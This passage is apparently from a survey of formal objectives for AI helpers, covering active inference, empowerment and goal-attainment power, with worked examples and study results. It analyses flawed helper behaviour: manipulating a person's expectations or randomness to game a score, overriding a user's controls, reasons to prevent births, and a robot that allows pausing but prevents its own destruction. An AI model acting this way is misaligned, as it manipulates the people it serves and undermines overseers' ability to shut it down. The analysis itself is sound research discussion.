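*Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to mobile robots that have to pass each other. The robot uses its own model to simulate the situation from the other's perspective, and can choose movements that lower the other's expected free energy. With two robots, this shortened the other's path by 13.7% and widened the gap between them by 25.8%, compared with standard active inference. The empathic robot's own path became 8.2% longer.

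If both paths were originally 10 meters long, the robot traveled 0.82 meters further to save the other agent 1.37 meters. On distance alone, the detour is worthwhile if the robot weights the other's distance at least 0.6 times as much as its own ($\lambda$ of about 0.37). The wider gap is also a benefit, so a lower weight might be enough. The robot gave way more when the others around it were altruistic and less when they were selfish, which the prisoner's dilemma agents couldn't do because their weights were fixed. Like self-referenced rewards, the method relies on the other agent having preferences similar to the robot's, which may not be true of a person crossing a corridor.

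Other work on active inference assumes a shared goal, so it doesn't need an altruistic weight. *Interactive inference* (2022) simulates two agents that must act together but may be unsure which of two goals they are pursuing. When neither had a strong preference, each inferred the goal from the other's movements until their beliefs and actions matched. When one agent knew the goal, it chose movements that made the goal easier to infer, even if they were less efficient than its direct route. This resembles the person in an assistance game who makes one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot.

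Agents can also tell each other what they believe, but Çatal and colleagues found that this can go wrong. Their agents searched a network of locations for a rewarding object and treated each other's beliefs as observations. In one simulation, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at one of two locations. Each exchange made them more confident, even though they couldn't move to gather evidence.

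Suppose two agents both think there is a 60% chance that a bowl is in the left cupboard, for the same reason. If each treats the other's belief as new evidence, both beliefs rise to 69% after one exchange, 84% after two and 96% after three. In another simulation by Çatal and colleagues, four agents were confident but wrong about where the object was. Each eventually visited that place and did not see the object, but the others' messages outweighed its own observation.

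Sharing only the evidence from new observations, and not prior beliefs, removed both problems in the simulations. In the bowl example, nobody has looked, so there is no evidence to share and the belief stays at 60%. By sharing prior beliefs, a helper that wants someone to be less uncertain could make her more confident without making her better informed. In tests across all starting positions, agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as those that shared beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate.

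### A predictable life or a good one

A helper whose task is to lower someone's surprise might do so by making her life monotonous. This is a version of the dark-room objection to active inference. The original objection, discussed in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Thornton, Friston and Clark, 2012), is that if organisms only want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but most don't.

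The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model $m$, so the relevant quantity is the average surprise given that model, $H(s \mid m)$. A dark room lowers the entropy of sensory input, $H(s)$, by making the input predictable, but an animal adapted to a rich environment expects light, food and company, so it finds the dark room surprising and leaves. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that agents minimizing expected free energy seek information, which gives them another reason to leave.

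The claim that the objection applies to care is inferred from the formulas. The prisoner's dilemma simulations couldn't have produced this failure, because they scored partners by their payoffs. Suppose a helper cooks for a woman who gives a probability of 0.60 to soup, 0.39 to pizza and 0.01 to gruel. She learns what she is having when the plate arrives, so her information gain equals the unpredictability of the dinner.

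| Dinner plan | Unpredictability | Surprise given her preferences | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruel every evening | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Soup every evening | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Soup 60% and pizza 40%, at random | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

A helper that only wanted her dinners to be predictable would be as satisfied with gruel as with soup. The standard reply, that the helper should also use her preferences, works here because gruel then scores badly. A helper that used her preferences but ignored her information gain would serve soup every evening. The full score favors a mixture of dishes, but only because she doesn't know which one is coming. If she knew the menu, the same mixture would score 0.68, worse than constant soup. A helper that minimized her full expected free energy could therefore lower it by creating uncertainty for her to resolve. She might welcome that at dinner,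 but not while waiting for a medical result.

The reply also requires the helper to get the recipient's preferences from somewhere other than its predictions about her. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that takes its preferences from its predictions. It prefers whatever its model is most certain about, so it would stay where it expects the least surprise unless an extra setting made it explore. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone give the example of someone who expects to drink too much tonight and asks her friends to stop her. If they all wanted only to make their predictions come true, her friends would encourage her to drink. The formula for $G$ avoids this by keeping predictions ($Q$) and preferences ($P$) separate. Sun and Firestone object that this brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do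 without them. That matters little to a designer, but it means that active inference can't supply the recipient's desires.

An incomplete list of preferences is also dangerous. Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. Few people would want to stay there, but a helper that modeled only someone's bodily needs would have every reason to build her such a room and would see no value in letting her friends in.

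A more serious problem arises if the helper can change what the woman expects. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) explain in *Controlled Optimism* that people acquire many of their goals through habit and from parents and peers. This helps to answer the original objection by explaining where preferences for a richer life come from, but it also means that a poor life can shape preferences. After months of gruel, the woman may give it a probability of 0.95. Gruel every evening then scores 0.05, lower than the 0.51 for the soup she used to prefer. A helper looking far enough ahead might therefore deliberately lower the woman's expectations, producing the adaptation to deprivation that Sen described.

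A designer could have the helper use the preferences a person had before it began to influence her. The helper would then have no incentive to lower her expectations, but it would also ignore tastes she later acquires for good reasons. This also wouldn't help someone whose expectations were already low. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent whose model treats sitting in the dark as its characteristic state would seek out a dark room. Similarly, if a withdrawn person has come to expect days alone with the curtains closed, a helper that minimizes her surprise will keep them closed.

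## Raising another agent's control over its future

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions could change her future, regardless of what she expects or wants. It therefore avoids a problem with helpers that work from a person's expectations, which will do little for someone who has learned to expect little. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the measure's appeal with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

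### How much an action determines

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state $S$ is the amount of uncertainty about $S$ that disappears once we know $A$:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Suppose a woman sets a lamp's switch to on or off, each half the time. If the switch always works, her action carries 1 bit of information about whether the lamp is on. If faulty wiring reverses the result 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so her action carries 0.53 bits. If the switch has no effect on the lamp, her action carries no information about it.

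Her habits matter too. If the switch works but she chooses "on" 90% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of the outcomes. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce, which is 1 bit for the working lamp. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity from an agent's next $n$ actions to the state it observes afterwards:

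$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n}; S_n \mid s)$$

The maximum is only a way of scoring the state $s$. Nobody has to behave in the way that achieves it.

When chance plays no part, as in the cupboard example, the formula reduces to counting outcomes, so a person who can reach 4 rooms of a house has $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If a robot opens a door to 5 more, she has $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. The same 5 rooms would add only 0.07 bits for someone who could already reach 100, so a helper that maximizes the bits it adds will favor people with few options.

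The designer still has to choose how far ahead to look and which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper, handles the second choice with a "sensor" that selects the components an agent cares about controlling. If the sensor registers only where the plates are, a foot pedal that changes the color of the kitchen lights would not count toward the agent's control. But choosing the sensor means deciding part of what matters to the agent.

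### The spread of random futures

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Someone with 5 possible moves has nearly 10 million sequences of 10 moves, and when outcomes are noisy, an algorithm also has to search for the best distribution over them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted something fast enough to use while a person was playing a game. They gave the assistant the reward

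$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

In one example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that wrongly infers that the person wants to go through B opens only B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens B and C, since also opening A or D would not increase it.

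Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the center:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, true goal among two candidates | 100% | 2.57 |
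| Goal inference, true goal missing from the two | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, fast approximation | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the person's true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and the assistant learned nothing new from this. Empowerment avoided this failure but took nearly twice as long as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals, so goal inference is the better choice when a designer has such a list.

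The fast approximation simulates random actions from the current state and measures the variance of the final positions. It adapts a method from Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), which sampled action sequences and counted the different end states. Variance is a cruder measure than a count. Two equally likely end points 10 meters apart have a variance of 25, while four equally likely end points spaced 1 meter apart in a line have a variance of 1.25, even though the second case has twice as many outcomes. Wind that scatters someone's papers also increases variance without giving that person any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation assumes the noise is small and similar everywhere.

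"AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" reports a test with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly to increase their empowerment, or control over future states, and 17% of the time with one trained without that goal. The first copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

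This is good evidence that the term helped, but both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site, so the test didn't show that empowerment was enough. When Du and colleagues raised $c$ too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a landed craft has few possible futures. The evidence on autonomy was weaker than the evidence on performance. Players rated their control of the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

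### The number of states another agent can reach

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which to try out random actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that a helper could learn by watching. They proposed three, each describing the choice available to the recipient, which they call the leader:

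- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, so states that it seldom reaches count for less.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action alone, which is much cheaper to compute.

Because the helper's own movements also change the state of the world, the helper could raise the entropy just by moving unpredictably. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore treat the helper's actions as known when they calculate entropic choice, so that only variety that comes from the leader counts.

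Franzmeyer and colleagues expect an agent to benefit from having more options. Their reason comes from work on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same useful subgoals. AI safety researchers usually cite this idea as a danger, because a machine might gather power whatever its goal. But if keeping options open is useful for most goals, Franzmeyer and colleagues argue, then giving someone more options should help with most goals that person might have.

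In their first test, a leader wanted an apple behind a door that only the helper could hold open. Helpers opened it if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In the second test, the door was always open, but the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers with a long horizon stayed out of the way, but some with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have few next moves in a dead end. Helpers using Du and colleagues' method opened the door at only one of the three horizons tested and blocked the dead end at two of them.

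Two larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game where two agents had to lift each apple together, the leader earned about as much with this helper as with one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers had been trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because immediate choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when it was caught or left the playing area. In both games, however, the helpers' reward was calculated from the leader's actual policy, which helpers would normally have to estimate. The leaders were also programs that had stopped learning, so the tests couldn't show how a person would adapt to such a helper.

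### Effective empowerment

Empowerment counts everything a person could do, including things she never would. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure her influence under her actual behavior. They call this effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

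Here $a^H_t$ is her action and $s^+$ is a state at a randomly chosen later time, usually soon but sometimes far ahead. The discount factor $\gamma$ controls how far into the future the measure extends. Because the formula adds up influence over time, an assistant can accept a small loss in her influence now to give her more later.

Contrastive learning makes this practical. The assistant learns to tell futures that followed a given moment from futures taken from other moments, once knowing the person's action and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much more likely her action made the future that followed. Suppose the plates end up in the left cupboard 50% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when she has just stepped left. If she steps left and they end up there, the assistant's reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.68 bits. The assistant needs no model of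 her goals and no simulator, but it must observe her actions.

Myers and colleagues first used Du and colleagues' block-moving task. With 2 blocks, the two methods eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, up to 10, the contrastive method was clearly better, and the older one did worse than an assistant acting at random. They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

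| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Random rollouts | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These results show that the idea can work beyond very small grids, though no real people took part in the experiments. The earlier methods were weak baselines, since even the best of them barely beat random actions in one kitchen and did worse than random in the others.

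Measuring actual behavior also has a drawback, because a helper can raise the measure by making someone act more randomly. Suppose a woman can reach 4 rooms but goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. Her empowerment is 2 bits, but her effective empowerment over that one choice is only 0.24 bits. A helper could raise it to 2 bits by making her wander evenly among the rooms, even if she wants to be in the kitchen. Immediate choice has the same flaw, because it is highest when the leader is undecided. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone pursuing a goal rationally tends to act predictably, whereas maximizing this kind of information requires randomness.

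### When more influence means more reward

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers this concern. Let $J$ be the person's average reward across all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she chooses noisily but rationally, with reliability $\beta$, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Rearranging gives $J \geq (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so effective empowerment sets a minimum on average reward. With $\beta = 1$ and an effective empowerment of 0.04 (in units based on natural logarithms), the average reward is at least 0.54. Raising effective empowerment to 0.09 raises the minimum to 0.82.

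The proof uses the person's goal to link information to reward. Over a long enough horizon, an action carries information about the distant future only because it reveals her goal. A noisy-rational person reveals her goal only to the extent that acting on it earns her reward, so if her actions carry a lot of information, she must be getting a lot of reward.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The less demanding one is that she can reach every state, given enough time. A room that nobody can open violates this, but a designer can leave such states out of the model. The other is that her possible goals are spread uniformly over states, so every state is equally likely to matter to her. The theorem depends mostly on this second assumption, because it turns influence over the world in general into influence over things she values.

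For example, suppose the woman can reach 4 rooms and the robot has time to open one more door. One door leads to the bathroom and the other to 5 closets. A robot maximizing her empowerment would open the door to the closets (3.17 bits against 2.32). If she were equally likely to want any of the 10 rooms, this would be the better choice, because she could then reach the room she wants 90% of the time instead of 50%. But suppose she wants the bathroom 30% of the time, one of the original 4 rooms 65% of the time, and each closet 1% of the time. She could then reach the room she wants 70% of the time if the robot opened the door to the closets, and 95% of the time if it opened the door to the bathroom.

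Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals call for a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. A designer could estimate this correction from what people generally do, which is easier than inferring each person's goal. But the method would then require an estimate of what people want.

Even with both assumptions, the theorem gives only a lower bound on an average. A change can raise the bound while reducing the actual average, and someone with an unusual goal may end up worse off even if the average rises.

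### Stopping where the next step is hard to predict

Language models that suggest code often start well and then write something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop sooner. Their method, Empower, starts with a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how predictable the rest is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation $i^*$ that satisfies

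$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability for the next $i$ pieces of text, and $\eta$ is the threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. With $\eta = 0.32$, the whole suggestion must have a probability above 80%. The first three pieces together have 85%, and the fourth would bring this down to 34%, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the next decision to the programmer. The method needs no human ratings. The 4,138 training programs were themselves written by a language model.

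In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on Python problems with Empower and with an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 pieces of text per suggestion. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use Empower ($p = 0.015$). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, a rate 31% higher than the 6.18% for the other assistant. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and participants later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion.

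The preference is promising, but the sample is small and the $p$-value is for a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives about 0.03). Only 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. Its suggestions were also about half as long, averaging 44 characters against 82. These figures work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People may therefore have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, not because of where its suggestions stopped. Comparing it with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short and rare would have tested this.

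Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed or random amount, but only in tests where a language model took the programmer's role. The next table shows the share of 554 programming problems that the assistant and the simulated programmer solved together on the first attempt.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
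| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although the gap in the fifth is within the margin of error. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted suggestions more often from an untrained assistant limited to 10 pieces of text than from Empower, but the pair solved fewer problems, so acceptance is a poor measure of help. The comparison didn't include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are more useful as a test of the stopping rule than as a guide to performance today.

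### Predictability as a stand-in for empowerment

The link between the stopping rule and effective empowerment is an inequality. What the programmer types next can't carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \leq H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Here $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the next piece of text she writes and $\ell^+$ is the later program. If the next piece is easy to predict, writing it herself gives her little effective empowerment, so the assistant can write it for her. The rule wouldn't work with the original definition of empowerment. She could type anything at any point, so writing routine code would give her as much control as making a major design decision.

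The inequality holds in only one direction. Text that is hard to predict may not matter, as when a programmer could call a variable "total" or "sum", and it is a small nuisance if the assistant stops for such a choice. It is worse if the assistant makes a predictable choice that matters. Suppose 97% of programmers would let a function overwrite old files and 3% would keep a backup. The choice has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, so the rule allows the assistant to make it, although it could matter a great deal to someone in the 3%. She can reject the suggestion only if she notices that it overwrites her files.

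The human study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. With $\eta = 4$, a training suggestion could continue until its total probability fell to 1 in 16. If a program contained a series of choices between two equally likely options, the assistant would learn to make three of them before stopping at the fourth. Ellis and colleagues chose this value because pilot participants tended to prefer it. That is a sensible way to design a product, but the looser threshold weakens the claim that the assistant leaves important decisions to the user.

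Empower is best understood as a rule for when to hand control back to the programmer. It doesn't calculate how much influence she will have afterwards, and its estimate covers only her next action. An assistant that maximized her influence over the finished program would also have to judge which decisions change the program most.

### More options and a better life

The strongest reason to use empowerment is that the assistant's list of the person's possible goals may be wrong. In Du and colleagues' grid, an assistant with the wrong list blocked the person's goal, while one that maximized empowerment kept clearing the person's path. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by switching to empowerment when the person seems stuck. This makes sense because empowerment is most useful to people with almost no options. Someone walled in by blocks will want at least one moved, whatever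 her goal is.

Supporters also argue that empowerment protects autonomy. Du and colleagues describe a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry her through. If it carries her to the far end whatever she does, her actions change nothing, so her empowerment is 0 bits. But if it carries her wherever she points, she can reach as many places as if she could walk there herself. Empowerment protects her control over what happens, but it doesn't require her to act for herself. Her empowerment also wouldn't fall if she gradually lost the ability to walk, unless the helper considered a future without the robot.

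A person can have an option without being able to use it. Heitzig and Potham object that the empowerment literature leaves out people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. Suppose a woman has forgotten the code to a door's combination lock. Some sequence of buttons still opens the door, so standard empowerment counts the room behind it as one she can reach. Effective empowerment handles this case better because it takes into account that she is unlikely to press the right buttons.

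A deeper objection is that people often want fewer options. Salge and colleagues warned in 2013 that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with little empowerment. The hovering spacecraft is an example of the same problem when the goal is someone else's. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. A child will leave them with far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but no one wants an assistant that tries to prevent them from becoming parents.

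Looking further ahead solves some of these cases. A child who pushes metal into an electrical socket may lose every later option, so a far-sighted helper would block the socket. It would also let someone walk into a dead end, because she can walk out again. But a long horizon makes the helper object more strongly to commitments that can't be undone. If a decision permanently limits someone to 4 rooms instead of 9, her control is 1.17 bits lower at every later moment, even if she is happy with the 4.

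The same problem arises when someone asks for a restriction. Suppose a woman trying to stop drinking asks the robot to keep one of her 9 rooms locked because the alcohol is in there. Locking it reduces her control by 0.17 bits. The robot might still agree if it predicts that drinking would take away more of her options later, but the calculation doesn't include her wish to stop.

The empowerment objective also doesn't specify whose influence to raise. Yang and colleagues show that raising one person's influence can lower a bystander's, and Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the objective's sign, so that the agent lowers empowerment, would produce a system for weakening political opponents.

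A designer could tell the helper never to stop people from giving up their own options. That rule would protect the parents and the woman who wants the room locked. It would also let the child reach the socket and the woman with the plates lock herself out by accident, unless the helper could tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. To do that, it would have to infer what the person was trying to do.

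## Measuring power by the goals a person could reach

Because empowerment ignores goals, a helper that maximizes it may increase someone's influence over things she will never care about. Goal-attainment power is meant to prevent this. The helper estimates the chance that she would reach each goal on a list if she tried, and combines these estimates into a single score.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such a list. A person stands in a hall with four rooms, and each of her possible goals is to enter one of them. The hall also has seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has three steps. If the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, she can enter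 any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches and leaves her unable to reach any goal.

This version of empowerment counts whole histories, but counting only final states gives the same ranking (6 bits versus 2.32 bits). Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

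### Influence, revealed goals and reached goals

A designer might try to fix this by rewarding the robot when the person's goal makes a difference to what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this goal revelation, and define it as the mutual information between her goal $G$ and the resulting history $\xi$:

$$\text{Rev} = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi)$$

When the doors work, anyone who sees which room she enters knows which one she wanted, so revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally likely goals. When only the switches work, she tries a door and nothing happens, whichever room she wants. Revelation is then 0, so this measure correctly favors the doors.

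Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

$$B \;\leq\; \text{Rev} \;\leq\; I(A \to \xi) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}$$

On the right, $\mathcal{E}$ is empowerment, the most information her actions could carry into the history. It is at least $I(A \to \xi)$, the information they carry when she acts as she normally would. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so the history can't contain more information about her goal than her actions carry into it.

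The lower bound $B$ on the left comes from how reliably she can reach her goals. An observer who guesses that she wanted whichever goal she reached is right at least as often as she succeeds. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, so if she succeeds often, she must reveal at least a minimum amount about which goal she wanted.

None of these guarantees works in reverse. The switches give a lot of empowerment but no revelation, and a scrambled interface can give revelation even if the person never succeeds. Suppose the woman with the plates has a remote control with one button for each cupboard, and each button opens its cupboard 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Revelation is 0.9 bits, and the floor is 0.53. If someone swaps the wires, each button opens the other cupboard instead, still 90% of the time. Revelation remains 0.9 bits,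 because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what she wanted. A robot that maximizes revelation therefore has no reason to prefer the working remote, even though the swapped one never opens the cupboard she wants.

These two cases are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state 58% of the time, and revelation and the floor did so 42% of the time. These environments had no irrelevant switches or scrambled controls, so agreement could be much lower in environments that do.

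Revelation may still be useful for monitoring a system that people already use. For a list of $N$ goals, an analyst needs to know how often people reach the goal they are pursuing ($\bar{P}$) and how many listed goals an average outcome satisfies ($\bar{K}$). Revelation is then at least

$$\bar{P}\log_2\frac{\bar{P}}{\bar{K}/N} + (1-\bar{P})\log_2\frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-\bar{K}/N}$$

With 8 goals, an 80% success rate and outcomes that satisfy 2 goals on average, this is 0.96 bits. But a system that always thwarted its users and satisfied 2 other goals would still score 0.42 bits, so the analyst must also check that people succeed more often than they would by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because that would corrupt the measurement.

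### From one goal to everyone's future

Only the ability to reach goals guarantees that people can get what they want, and Heitzig and Potham's objective measures that ability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) first presented the objective, and their 2026 paper derives most of it from axioms. The objective has several layers, each combining the results of the one before.

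**Capability for one goal.** A goal $g$ is a set of states, and the person's capability for it in state $s$ is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor, and capability is 0 if time runs out first. This is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for delay. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 and she is certain to get there in three steps, her capability is 0.97. The expected value depends on how the robot's model predicts she would act if she had that goal.

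Heitzig and Potham require capability to depend only on the probability of each course of events, and to be computable one step at a time. They also require that an outcome shared by two options doesn't affect which option ranks higher. As in expected utility theory, these axioms imply that capability must be calculated by averaging over possible next states, though they allow capabilities to be transformed before and after averaging. They acknowledge that using a plain average with a constant discount is a pragmatic choice.

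**One person's power.** The next layer adds up her capabilities across the list:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If every goal on the list counts equally and goals can be compared independently, the formula must be a sum of transformed capabilities. Another axiom favors reliability by requiring that a person gain power when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A third requires that delaying every goal equally never change which situation ranks higher. Together, these axioms require raising each capability to an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1. The logarithm follows from requiring power to add up across independent activities.

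With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can reach either of two goals for certain has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. With $\zeta = 1$, both would have 1 bit, so the larger exponent gives more weight to reliability.

Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$ partly for symmetry. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes then has 2 bits, and someone whose outcome is picked at random from the four has −2. This is a weak argument, because they also require the list to include at least one goal that the current state satisfies, which prevents individual power from going below zero. (The examples here leave that goal out.)

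**Power across people.** The third layer combines individual scores:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 3 bits each get a combined score of $-\log_2(1/8 + 1/8) = 2$. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the combined score falls to 0.91, although their individual scores still add up to 6. The form of the combined score follows from treating people anonymously, ignoring equal delays, giving no weight to people with unlimited power, and preferring transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful. One could replace the preference for transfers with an axiom that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another equally powerful person.

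This gives limited protection to a person's last choice. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's bit. But if three people have 1 bit each, taking one person's bit raises the score if it leaves each of the other two with more than 2 bits. A higher $\xi$ strengthens the protection. At $\xi = 3$, no gain to seven others who also start with 1 bit can justify taking one person's bit.

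The formula also favors small populations. A third person with 3 bits lowers the score of the first two from 2 to 1.42. If the robot could influence the number of births, it would therefore have a reason to prevent them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings.

**Power over time and under uncertainty.** The final measure is

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right], \qquad D = \sum_{k \geq 0} \frac{\gamma_r^{k}}{2^{\eta P_k}}$$

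where $P_k$ is everyone's combined power $k$ steps from now and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor. The axioms allow the robot to prefer either steady or uneven power, and either safe or risky prospects. Heitzig and Potham choose steadiness and safety by making $\eta$ and $\rho$ positive. With both at 1 and no discounting, 2 bits at each of two moments score 1, while 3 bits followed by 1 bit score 0.68. For a single moment, a certain 2 bits score 2, while an even chance of 3 bits or 1 bit scores 1.68.

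**Soft maximization.** The robot chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power it expects to follow. With $\beta_r = 5$, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action worth one extra bit as the alternative. This is meant to limit the damage if the world model is wrong or the formula omits an important aspect of power. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig explains that even full maximization would protect humanity only relative to the robot's world model and this definition of power.

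Softness is also risky, because the robot takes every available action with some probability, including disastrous ones. The 2025 paper considers a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which could destroy the world. It suggests having the robot plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but then act less randomly than the plan assumed.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow orders, accept correction and be careful about irreversible changes. The support for its various behaviors differs.

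| Behavior | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Proved for one noisy-rational person |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Formula proved for one person and a robot that values only present power; best number of requests found numerically |
| Commits in advance to how it will respond | Proved for one perfectly rational person |
| Allows pausing but prevents its destruction | Derived for one person with fixed chances of pressing each button, partly by approximation and numerical calculation |
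| Fetches a key, opens a door and moves aside | Simulated in five runs with one person |
| Delays irreversible actions, follows social norms, divides resources equally | Argued, with some small worked examples |

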